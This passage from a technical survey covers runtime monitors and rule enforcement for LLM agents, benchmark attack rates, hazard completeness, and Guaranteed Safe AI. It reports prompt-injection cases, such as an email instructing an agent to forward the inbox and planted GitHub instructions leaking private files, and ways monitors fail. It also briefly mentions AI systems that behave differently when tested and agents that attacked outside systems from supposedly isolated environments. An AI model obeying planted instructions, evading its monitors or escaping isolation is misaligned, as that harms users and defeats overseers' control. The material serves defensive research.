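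An office agent rarely has such a backup, because no simple verified program can take over an arbitrary task. Designers instead choose among weaker fallbacks. Progent can end the run, ask the user, or return an error that explains the refusal. The rule language AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) can also run a predefined action or ask the LLM to reconsider.

| Fallback | Suitable when | Main weakness |
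|---|---|---|
| End the task | Nothing is half finished | May leave a customer with neither a flight nor a refund |
| Return an error with the reason | The agent can safely try another way | The agent may repeat the blocked call |
| Ask a person | The answer is uncertain and the person has time | People approve out of habit |
| Run a predefined action | A safe response exists for this state | Somebody must build and verify it |
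| Follow a plan checked in advance | The task follows known procedures | The plan may not fit what the agent finds |

The predefined action is closest to runtime assurance, and it has to suit the situation. One hand-written AgentSpec rule makes an automated car keep a longer distance when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. A rule that an LLM wrote to prevent collisions made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within 5 metres. It prevented the collisions in the tests, but stopping suddenly risks a collision from behind.

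Before the agent starts, Soteria has the LLM write a plan in a small programming language. A verifier checks that every call meets its tool's conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every possible run obeys the rules. In one example, the verifier rejects a plan that cancels a reservation if the customer booked it within 24 hours, because the plan never checks whether the customer has already flown. The LLM then has to repair the plan. If the LLM cannot produce a fully verified plan within a fixed number of attempts, Soteria uses the best partial one and relies on the monitor for the rest. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent consults the remaining steps of the plan. Planning ahead guards against problems that a monitor judging one call at a time would detect too late, such as a refund that turns out to be forbidden after the agent has cancelled the flight.

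The monitor can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues argue that if regulations require guarantees, the only acceptable default is to block all calls until the monitor works again. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, design a controller that can always tighten its limits or stop the agent, and prove that it therefore always has a permitted response. Whether stopping is harmless depends on what the agent was doing, and the proof does not cover this.

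### Policies over paths

Ordinary access control cannot express a rule such as "no outside channel after reading the private file", because it ignores earlier actions. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy that takes the path into account as a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1].$$

$A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ is the path so far (the type, input and output of each of its $i$ steps), and $s^*$ is the proposed next step. $\Sigma$ is a record shared by all of the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that carrying out $s^*$ would violate policy $j$. It must be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same values gets the same answer.

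Access control is the special case that returns 0 if the agent is allowed to perform this type of action and 1 otherwise, regardless of the path and $\Sigma$. A prompt changes which steps the LLM is likely to propose but does not evaluate them, so it is not a special case.

One of their policies concerns data sent outside the organisation. If sensitivity is rated from 0 to 10, an external email scores 0 when the agent has read nothing sensitive and 0.7 when it has read a document rated 7. Another policy needs the shared record. A bank may separate its advisers, who know about pending deals, from its traders. If an adviser's agent delegates a task to a trader's agent, it is impossible to tell from either agent's path alone that information may have crossed the barrier.

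To combine the policies, Kaptein and colleagues compute

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j),$$

and the organisation sets thresholds above which the monitor intervenes or blocks. They describe $v_i$ as the probability of at least one violation, which is correct only if the policies' violations are independent. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64. If all twenty react to the same doubt about one email, the true probability could be as low as 0.05. They acknowledge that many low scores can block an action that no single policy would block, and that nobody yet has enough labelled records to turn the scores into real probabilities. The paper contains no experiments, and two of its authors work for Kyvvu, a company that sells such a monitor.

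For most rules, a yes-or-no answer avoids this problem. MENTOR gives one, classifying a call as safe only if the agent can still complete the task afterwards while complying with the manual. To decide this, it turns the manual into a game between the agent and its environment, much like the safety games used to compute a safe set, and marks the calls that make a violation unavoidable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that monitors such as AgentSpec guarantee safety only for one step or a short horizon. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes Progent's checks as local rather than over sequences, although Progent does revise its rules as the agent learns more.

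### Who writes the rules

AgentSpec's rules were originally written by hand. Each has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a rule might run before a bank transfer, check whether the recipient is a family member, and ask the user if not. A few rules can cover many situations. In tests with a simulated household robot, one rule about pouring liquids covered 96 hazardous scenarios. But somebody has to think of each rule, and a rule written for one company's tools may not fit another's.

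Organisations with a written policy can generate rules from it. In MENTOR, one LLM translates the policy manual into formulas, a second writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not, and a program checks the formulas against the labels. A third LLM settles any disagreements. Soteria also starts with an LLM's translation, but people then go through the policy clause by clause and add what is missing. Both systems generate the rules once per manual or domain and reuse them for every task.

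Progent generates rules from the user's request, so they can be much narrower. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent emails and posting a summary to Slack, so an LLM proposes a wider policy. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

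$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A logic solver checks this condition, and any policy that fails it needs approval. If one of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox, the LLM may propose a rule that permits this, but the rule cannot take effect without approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval.

RATION, published in October 2026, adds limits based on past behaviour. An LLM extracts explicit constraints from the request, such as the recipient of an email or a maximum payment. It also assigns the task to a category. Records of earlier runs provide each category with a list of usual tools and with thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text processed. These totals can reveal harm that isn't visible in any single call. For instance, an agent may have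 permission to restart a service, but restarting it repeatedly keeps it offline.

RATION blocks a call that breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool outside the list. If a call exceeds a threshold, RATION only pauses the agent to make it reconsider, then raises the threshold by half. The thresholds can't be strict limits because each is set at the 95th percentile of normal runs, so about one normal run in 20 exceeds it.

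The thresholds also contribute less than the name "risk-based access control" suggests. In the telecommunications tasks of one benchmark, explicit constraints alone cut the attack success rate from 42.3 to 14.7 per cent, and the tool list cut it to 6.4 per cent. Adding the thresholds did not change that figure. On another benchmark, the thresholds lowered the attack success rate from 5.9 to 1.4 per cent, but the share of attacked tasks that the agent still completed also fell, from 63.6 to 57.3 per cent.

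### Measured safety and task success

AgentSpec's hand-written rules eliminated every hazardous action by the household robot. Without the rules, up to 79 per cent of tasks in a category ended in a hazard. The rules also lowered the robot's success rate on safe tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Checking the rules took 1 to 3 milliseconds, excluding any time spent waiting for a person or for an LLM to reconsider, while a typical run took 10 to 25 seconds.

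AgentSpec rules written by an LLM prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues give 95.56 per cent as both the precision of the LLM-written rules and the share of risky cases they stopped. But they also report a recall of 70.96 per cent. Recall is the share of risky cases that the rules catch, so the rules probably missed about 29 per cent.

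Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent without lowering task success, and on the ASB benchmark from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. In these tests they automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0 per cent reflects how well the LLM wrote the policies rather than the solver's guarantee. When people reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Progent also lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks, from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent.

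Du and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, retested Progent alongside RATION. Each cell below shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Benchmark | No defence | Progent | RATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5 / 86.0 | 7.1 / 80.9 | 0.0 / 83.6 |
| ASB | 46.8 / 77.8 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.0 / 80.0 |
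| AgentDyn (the agent must plan as it goes) | 53.7 / 68.3 | 2.2 / 6.7 | 1.4 / 63.3 |
| DTap (14 fields, attacks devised by another agent) | 38.7 / 80.7 | 31.1 / 77.1 | 16.5 / 80.4 |

Progent looks secure on AgentDyn, but its agent completed hardly any tasks. Another defence, which removes seemingly unnecessary tools before the task begins, stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but its agent completed no tasks. A low attack success rate therefore means little without the task completion rate. On DTap, one attack in six still got past RATION.

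The comparison somewhat favours RATION, because RATION's designers ran the comparison and set its thresholds using runs on similar tasks in the same benchmarks. They measured overhead in tokens (units of text that the model reads or writes) rather than time. On DTap's telecommunications tasks, RATION used a third more tokens than an undefended agent, while Progent used 2.6 times as many, probably because it calls an LLM repeatedly to revise its policy.

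Soteria was tested on compliance with company policy, not on resistance to attacks. On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four LLMs, its agents never violated a rule, whereas the best baseline complied in 93 per cent of cases. They also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best baseline, which supports He and colleagues' claim that a plan for what to do after a refusal matters as much as the refusal. A monitor that blocks every call violating the specification should produce perfect compliance, so this result confirms that the monitor works but not that the specification is right. Anand and colleagues also report that small open models with MENTOR complied better than unprotected commercial models.

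Even the best of these rates may be too high for a particular company. Suppose one in 1,000 of the calendar agent's tasks involves a planted instruction to leak private details, and 1 per cent of these attacks succeed. The agent then leaks in one task in 100,000, which is 37 times the bound of 2.7 in 10 million calculated earlier.

### Untrusted labels, general tools and wrong rules

A rule about where data came from depends on an accurate record of its origin. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied an established monitor for temporal rules to recorded attacks from two benchmarks, and concluded that any enforcement that depends on history requires trustworthy records of origin. For example, in tests of RATION, attacks tailored to it succeeded in up to 15.7 per cent of runs, mainly because the design trusted the descriptions that come with tools. Restoring known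 good descriptions before each run reduced this to 1.2 per cent. That remedy works for tool descriptions because they rarely change, but it cannot protect the emails and web pages an agent reads, which have no known good version to restore.

General tools are a more fundamental problem. A rule for an email tool can name the permitted recipients, but a shell (a tool that runs any command) accepts whole programs, and no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will do something forbidden. The rules must therefore either block some harmless programs or let some harmful ones through. In AgentSpec's coding tests, the agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions. The hand-written rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. The share rises to just over 91 per cent without two categories in which the programs did not contain the flaw in question. People who inspected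 the flagged programs found 58 of them harmless.

Browsers pose a similar problem, because the position of a click does not show what the button does. Shi and colleagues leave such agents out of Progent's scope. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running generated code in a sandbox (an isolated environment) where the monitor can treat each request to the operating system as a separate step. For high-risk uses, they suggest restricting code execution itself. If the calendar agent only needs to list events, change them and send emails, three narrow tools are far easier to constrain than a browser that can do all three.

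Generated rules can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. When asked to prevent dangerous pouring, the LLM writing rules for AgentSpec banned all pouring, including watering plants. Its rule for driving in fog or rain limited the car's speed only in the fast lane. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees similarly depend on human-written policies being correct and complete.

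A solver can prove that one policy is narrower than another, but not that either matches what the company meant. MENTOR's designers accept that agreement between its translated rules and its example runs is only some evidence that the translation is correct. An LLM writes both, so the same misreading of the manual can appear in both. To test for this, a company could have someone who has not seen the generated rules judge a sample of real runs using only the manual, then compare those judgements with the monitor's verdicts.

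## Completeness in open environments

A monitor can enforce all of its rules and still let the agent cause harm, because the rules come from a list of hazards that may be incomplete. Most agents work in an open environment where, unlike on a chessboard, nobody can list all the objects, events and actors in advance. In *Bounding the open context* (University of York, 2020), Simon Burton, a safety director at Bosch, argues that engineers cannot fully specify a road when they design a car because it is too complex to predict and keeps changing, so their understanding of it will never be complete.

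### What can be missing

A list or a model can be incomplete in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The table gives an example of each for the calendar agent.

| What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| A loss nobody named | The agent always moves the most junior person's meetings, and nobody had counted unfair treatment as a loss |
| A hazard nobody found | The agent writes the medical reason into the description of Bob's meeting, where every attendee can read it |
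| A variable the model lacks | Bob's assistant reads his email, but the model does not record who can open a mailbox |
| A transition the model gets wrong | In the model an update moves one meeting, but the real tool moves the whole weekly series |
| A sensor that misreports | The email tool reports success although the mail server rejected the message |
| A world that has changed | A mailing list that used to contain only staff gains an outside consultant |

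The leak through the meeting description is easy to overlook. Doshi and colleagues' information-flow rule for this agent restricts what goes into calls to the email tool. But the update tool also shows text to people, so the agent could obey the rule and still disclose the appointment.

A formal proof would not help with any of the six, as becomes clear when the argument for an agent's safety is split into three claims:

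1. Everything that can happen in the real system can also happen in the model.
2. Everything that can happen in the model obeys the rules.
3. Nothing that obeys the rules causes an unacceptable loss.

The proof establishes only claim 2. Claim 3 is false if the team missed a loss or a hazard, and a missing variable, a wrong transition or a faulty sensor makes claim 1 false. A change in the world can also make claim 1 or claim 3 false years after the team completed a correct proof.

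Faster verification does not change this. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that several companies are building AI systems to verify software in hours or days, where human experts need years. Somebody still has to write the specification first, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the software.

### How ISO 21448 treats the unknown

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the car industry's standard for harm that occurs without any fault. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera might be unable to detect a pedestrian against low sun. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it does not apply here because the camera isn't broken. ISO 21448 calls the low sun a triggering condition.

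*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the team knows them and whether they make the system behave hazardously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Following a car on a dry road | A pedestrian in front of low sun |
| **Unknown** | An odd-looking vehicle that the car happens to handle well | A polished tanker whose reflection looks like a free lane |

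The tanker example can be given only in hindsight, because a scenario that an engineer can write down is no longer unknown. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), this approach was original because it explicitly addressed scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

Engineers treat known and unknown scenarios differently. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety argument for an emergency brake that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians, describes the process. The developers first verify that the system meets its requirements in the known hazardous scenarios. Then they look for unknown ones, for example by driving on public roads, and add any they find to the known set. Finally, they estimate how likely the system is to encounter a hazardous scenario they have not found. If that likelihood is too high, they modify the system and repeat the process.

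The standard presents the four classes as areas in a diagram, and the aim is to shrink the hazardous areas. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) warns that the areas represent numbers of scenarios, not risk. Suppose a team fixes nine hazardous scenarios that would each have caused one injury in a billion hours, but misses a tenth scenario that causes one in 10 million hours. The team has eliminated 90 per cent of the hazardous scenarios but only 8 per cent of the risk.

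The same paper notes that triggering conditions usually depend on the scenario. If low sun occurs in 2 per cent of driving time and dense traffic in 10 per cent, an engineer who assumes independence expects both together in 0.2 per cent. But in winter the sun is low during the rush hour, so the true figure might be 1 per cent, five times as high.

The standard leaves its users to estimate how many hazardous scenarios exist and how probable they are, but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* criticises the standard's initial risk evaluation as a step backwards from ISO 26262 because it considers severity and controllability but not exposure. A limit on harm per hour makes sense only if someone also estimates the remaining risk per hour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*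 (2025) adds that manufacturers must keep monitoring vehicles after release, partly to check whether that estimate was accurate.

### Does STPA cover every control error?

Unlike a workshop, STPA has a claim to completeness, because its four questions cover every kind of control error. A controller can only withhold an action or give it, and an action it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. For a diagram with 20 control actions, an analyst considers 80 possible errors without having to imagine an accident first. ISO 21448 mentions STPA as a way to find triggering conditions. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper, examines how suitable STPA is for this by applying it to an autonomous vehicle.

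The objection is that the analyst considers only the actions in the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues drew three controllers for their AI company: an oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent. They kept the diagram simple because one with every monitor, access rule and review step would have been too dense to use. But it leaves out an outsider who plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions made an agent read private files and then publish their contents. If the diagram shows only the user giving the agent instructions, the analyst has no reason to ask what happens when an outsider does.

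STPA would handle the stranger well once somebody added them to the diagram, but adding them is the hard part, and the four questions don't help with it. Contexts have the same problem. An analyst who asks when sending an email is dangerous will consider Bob's assistant only if the list of variables includes who can open a mailbox. STPA therefore gives a complete classification of the errors in a given diagram, as the incident types in the quantitative risk norm of Warg and colleagues do for collisions, but neither method shows that the team has found every cause.

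Some harm also builds up while every control works as designed. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to find two such scenarios. In the first, a company upgrades the model inside its coding agent, and the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the monitors keep settings chosen for the old model. In the second, the agent's code and tests gradually fill the company's codebase, until reviewers are judging its new work against a standard that the agent largely wrote itself. An STPA analyst could record the first as an unsafe control action ("the company upgrades the model before recalibrating the monitors"), but only after adding whoever decides on upgrades to the diagram.

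A team can reduce this weakness by having someone from another department, such as security or customer support, draw the control structure independently. Controllers that appear in only one of the two diagrams show where the first analysis was too narrow, but the comparison won't reveal controllers missing from both.

### What a clean record shows

Testing and experience can reveal harm that nobody predicted, so a long record without losses is some evidence that the team has not missed much. Suppose an agent has completed $n$ independent tasks without a loss, and the true probability of a loss per task is $p$. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

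$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The calendar agent performs 1,000 tasks a day, and its permitted probability of a leak, worked out earlier, is 2.7 in 10 million per task.

| Time without a leak | Tasks | Upper bound per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 year | 365,000 | 8.2 in a million |
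| 30 years | 11 million | 2.7 in 10 million |

After a year without leaks, the bound is still 30 times too high. A single leak would raise its numerator from 3 to about 4.7, and the team would then need 17.6 million tasks, or 48 years, with no other leak.

A clean record can be weaker evidence of safety than it appears. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of a clean million miles, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is three failures in a million miles. The paper adds that even this kind of inference may stop holding if people drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them.

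A vendor with many customers can collect evidence faster. If 500 companies use its calendar agent, they complete 11 million tasks in about 22 days. But this evidence only shows that the average leak rate is low. The rate could still be high at a clinic whose calendar is full of diagnoses.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the variety of past events to estimate how often new types will occur. Suppose the calendar team logs 400 unexpected events in a year, such as rejected emails and duplicated meetings, and sorts them into types. If 12 types have occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next event is of a type nobody has seen is

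$$\frac{\text{types seen once}}{\text{all events}} = \frac{12}{400} = 3\%.$$

We can see why this works by removing one event from the log and asking whether its type would then be new. It would be if no other event in the log had that type, which is true of 12 of the 400 events.

The team should compare the 3 per cent chance with the permitted leak rate, because even a chance that small may be too high. Twelve events of new types in 365,000 tasks is about 3.3 per 100,000 tasks. If one in 100 such events leaked something private, they would cause 3.3 leaks in 10 million tasks. Leaks from types of event that nobody has yet seen would then alone exceed the permitted 2.7 in 10 million.

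The estimate depends on how the team sorts events into types. If the team merges "attendee has left the company" and "attendee has a new address" into "wrong address", fewer types will have occurred only once, so the estimate will fall even though the agent has not changed. The estimate also does not measure the severity of the unseen types, which may be harmless or may include the worst accident the agent will cause.

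Both calculations need assumptions that often fail in an open environment:

- The environment stays the same. Years of clean records do not cover a mailing list that gained an outside member yesterday.
- The tasks are independent. An agent that handles one weekly meeting 500 times has in effect taken one test, not 500.
- The tasks in the record resemble those to come. An attacker deliberately looks for the unusual input that fails, so its frequency in past data is irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn of an AI system that recognises a test and behaves differently during it.
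- The agent stays the same. After an update to its LLM, the count of clean tasks has to start again unless the team can argue that the change does not matter.
- Somebody notices every loss. If people report only one leak in ten, the upper bound after a clean record is ten times as high, and 30 years of testing become 300.

A team can seldom gather enough evidence about rare, severe losses by counting, and the evidence may be out of date by the time the team has it. Counting is more useful for frequent, minor events and for showing that an agent is not safe enough.

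### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles per hour (11 km/h) before stopping again. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

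In its November 2023 recall report to the US road-safety regulator, Cruise said the taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, as programmed, instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this.

Pulling over makes sense after a light knock from the side, because a stationary car in traffic can cause another accident. Here, this fallback did further harm because the software had misjudged the situation. A proof that the taxi always pulls over after a side impact would not have prevented that harm. The analysis needed to treat pulling over as a control action that can itself be unsafe, with "a person may be under the car" as part of the context. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety researcher Philip Koopman similarly concludes that a standard manoeuvre for reaching a state of minimal risk is inadequate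 in complex situations, and that after a collision a car needs an accurate model of what has happened.

Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To rule out even the higher rate, once every 10 million miles, with 95 per cent confidence, it would have needed to drive 30 million miles without such a crash.

### Narrowing the environment or the task

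If a team cannot list everything in an open environment, it can make the environment less open. Burton, in his article for the University of York, recommends starting with a restricted set of scenarios that engineers can handle with high confidence, then extending the operational design domain as they learn more. Doshi and colleagues likewise prefer narrow agents to general-purpose ones, and think some high-stakes tasks may be unsuitable for any agent. Khlaaf also considers general-purpose agents too broad to assess.

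Burton also points out that each restriction can introduce new ways to fail. A car that may drive itself only in good light has to measure the light continuously, and the sensor may be wrong. It also has to hand control back to the driver more often, which is risky. If the calendar agent may handle only internal meetings, it needs a reliable way to tell which meetings are internal.

A restriction on an agent works only if it is actually in place. During tests by leading AI companies in 2026, agents attacked outside organisations' systems from environments that their developers had assumed were isolated.

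Denying by default, as least privilege recommends, is a good defence against an unforeseen tool. Doshi and colleagues mention proposals for open markets where agents would find new tools by themselves, and an agent limited to three named tools could not use any new tool it found. But the rule does not prevent the leak through the meeting description, because the agent needs the update tool for its job.

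### Limits that need no hazard list

A team can also limit how much damage the agent is able to do, whatever the cause. Suppose one action can affect at most $m$ people, the agent can take at most $r$ such actions per hour, and people need at most $T$ hours to notice a problem and stop it. The number of people affected is then at most

$$m \cdot r \cdot T.$$

If the calendar agent may send at most 150 emails an hour, each to one recipient, and someone notices a fault within four hours, at most 600 people receive a faulty email. Without the hourly limit, an agent stuck in a loop, sending ten emails a second, would send 144,000 in those four hours. Setting the limit doesn't require predicting what might cause such a loop.

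The team can reduce each factor separately, or make the action reversible for a while. For example, emails could wait in an outbox for 30 minutes, which prevents the harm completely, but only if a person or program finds the fault and deletes them in that time. A backup that the agent cannot delete gives similar protection for files. The team can also limit the runway robot's speed. At 0.7 metres per second it hits with a quarter of the energy it has at 1.4, whether it strikes a person, a lamp or something nobody thought of.

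Such a limit would also have helped in San Francisco. A rule that a car must not move after a collision until a person has checked it would have kept the taxi still, without anyone having to foresee that a pedestrian could be trapped underneath. However, the rule would also make cars block roads after minor collisions, and staying still on a railway crossing is dangerous.

A limit on quantity is of little use when even one action is intolerable, such as an email that discloses a diagnosis to the person who least should know it. For such actions, the limit has to be zero or the agent has to get an independent decision each time. A limit on one channel may also leave another open. An agent limited to 150 emails an hour may still be able to change thousands of calendar entries.

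Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for a British research programme, gives a more general limit as an example of a safety specification. It sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the agent did nothing. For the Cruise taxi, doing nothing would have meant staying where it had stopped, and pulling over would have failed the test. This limit does not require a list of hazards, but unlike a cap on emails, it requires a definition of harm and a model good enough to predict both outcomes. A model that did not include the pedestrian under the taxi would have wrongly predicted that pulling over was harmless.

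### Noticing that an assumption has failed

A team that has written down its assumptions can have software check some of them while the agent works. Specific assumptions, such as "this mailing list contains only staff", are the easiest to check. ISO 21448 requires scenarios both inside and outside the operational design domain, because engineers must test whether the car detects that it has left the domain.

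It is harder to watch for departures that nobody has described. Marín and Chaudhary propose RiskGate, a monitor that compares an agent's observed capacity to act correctly, $S$, with an estimate of the risk it cannot observe directly. The monitor allows an action only if

$$S \ge U + SB + RG + \varepsilon.$$

$U$ measures whether the agent's behaviour has drifted from its usual pattern. $SB$ measures whether it treats groups of people differently. $RG$ covers actions that look harmless alone but not in sequence, such as five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin.

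To measure drift, RiskGate uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. If $q_i$ is the usual share of tool $i$ in the agent's calls and $p_i$ is its recent share, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose the calendar agent's calls are usually 50 per cent listing events, 20 per cent updating them and 30 per cent sending emails. If the shares change to 50, 5 and 45 per cent, $D$ is about 0.11. The agent is sending many more emails per update, which may mean it is stuck in a loop or that someone has manipulated it. If instead it puts a diagnosis into one email, the shares stay the same, so $D$ does not change.

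Drift detection is therefore suited to harm that builds up, and it can react only after some bad behaviour has occurred. The comparison between groups could reveal that the agent always moves junior employees' meetings, but only if somebody had chosen to compare people by seniority. Marín and Chaudhary conjecture that their three terms cover the known failures of agents, and accept that deception by the agent may need further terms. They leave empirical evaluation to later work, so it is unclear how many real problems RiskGate would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

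### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious response is to improve the model until a proof about it is also strong evidence about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible.

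"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that an AI system may have helped to write, but human experts have checked every part of it. A level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A single system could combine levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

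People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, so they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety under each one. Safety games treat the environment the same way.

They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy with a proof of safety over $n$ steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

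$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in a million and the calendar agent does 365,000 tasks a year, each counted as one step, this gives 69 per cent for a year. To meet the agent's permitted leak rate, the team would need an $\epsilon$ of 2.7 in 10 million and a reason to believe it. If the only evidence is that the model has not been wrong so far, the $3/n$ rule applies again and the team needs 11 million tasks without a model error. A proof of safety therefore reduces the evidence needed only if the team can justify the model in another way, for instance from physics or the software's design.

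The second reply is that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because the system needs to predict only one course of events well enough for its plan to succeed, whereas a safety proof has to cover every course of events that could do harm. An accurate model inside a neural network would also be of little use to a verifier that cannot read it. The third reply, which is stronger, is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets other people examine them.

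### Critics and later work

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal leaves its supporters with another unsolved problem, which is showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time examining specific threats. One of his examples is a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists do not yet know what much of human genetic material does, so nobody could write the model that such a proof needs. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* likewise argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees in the near term.

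*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough if the danger begins at 50. If the model allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more, a proof of safety in the model carries over to the world. Ammann also proposes checking observations against the model during operation and switching to a simple backup controller when they disagree. The verifier then needs to look only a few steps ahead, to confirm that the backup could still take over safely.

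One commenter on this reply considers it laughable to claim that such models could be both sound and useful, and another asks what such a model of human psychology would look like. For the calendar agent, a model could assume that Bob might forward any email to anyone. An email with only the new meeting time is harmless even then, so the agent can still work. A specification that a chatbot must never persuade anyone to harm themselves is harder to meet. If the model assumes that a person might react to any sentence in any way, no sentence is safe and the verifier rejects them all. If the model excludes some reactions, someone has to justify the exclusion from psychology, which is far less certain than physics. The approach can therefore work when some useful action is safe even in the worst case, but otherwise it offers little.

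The commenters also object that monitoring during operation would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This criticism applies to the word "guarantee" more than to the method. The proof shows that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong so that a backup can take over. But the backup helps only if the monitor detects the error in time and the backup itself is safe in a situation the model failed to predict. The Cruise taxi's backup was to pull over, which dragged a pedestrian trapped under the car.

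Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. The programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that such AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. It later dropped a second round of projects on physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

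ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of world models, but the programme has moved towards the kind of problem its critics thought suitable. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between critical systems such as power grids. A programming language defines what each instruction does, so a model of software can be far more accurate than a model of a street or an office.

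Even with the move to software, people still have to judge what to specify. In the revised plan, Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the plan funds tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For example, a firewall can be proven to block every message its specification forbids, but it will still let through messages sent with an operator's stolen password if the specification allows them.

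## Judging and maintaining a constraint model

No proof can show that a team has listed every hazard, so someone has to judge whether its constraint model is good enough to use. This reviewer seldom has time to repeat the analysis, but can follow the links between its parts, look for missing links, and ask what evidence supports the others.

### Four checks in order

1. Every loss leads to at least one hazard.
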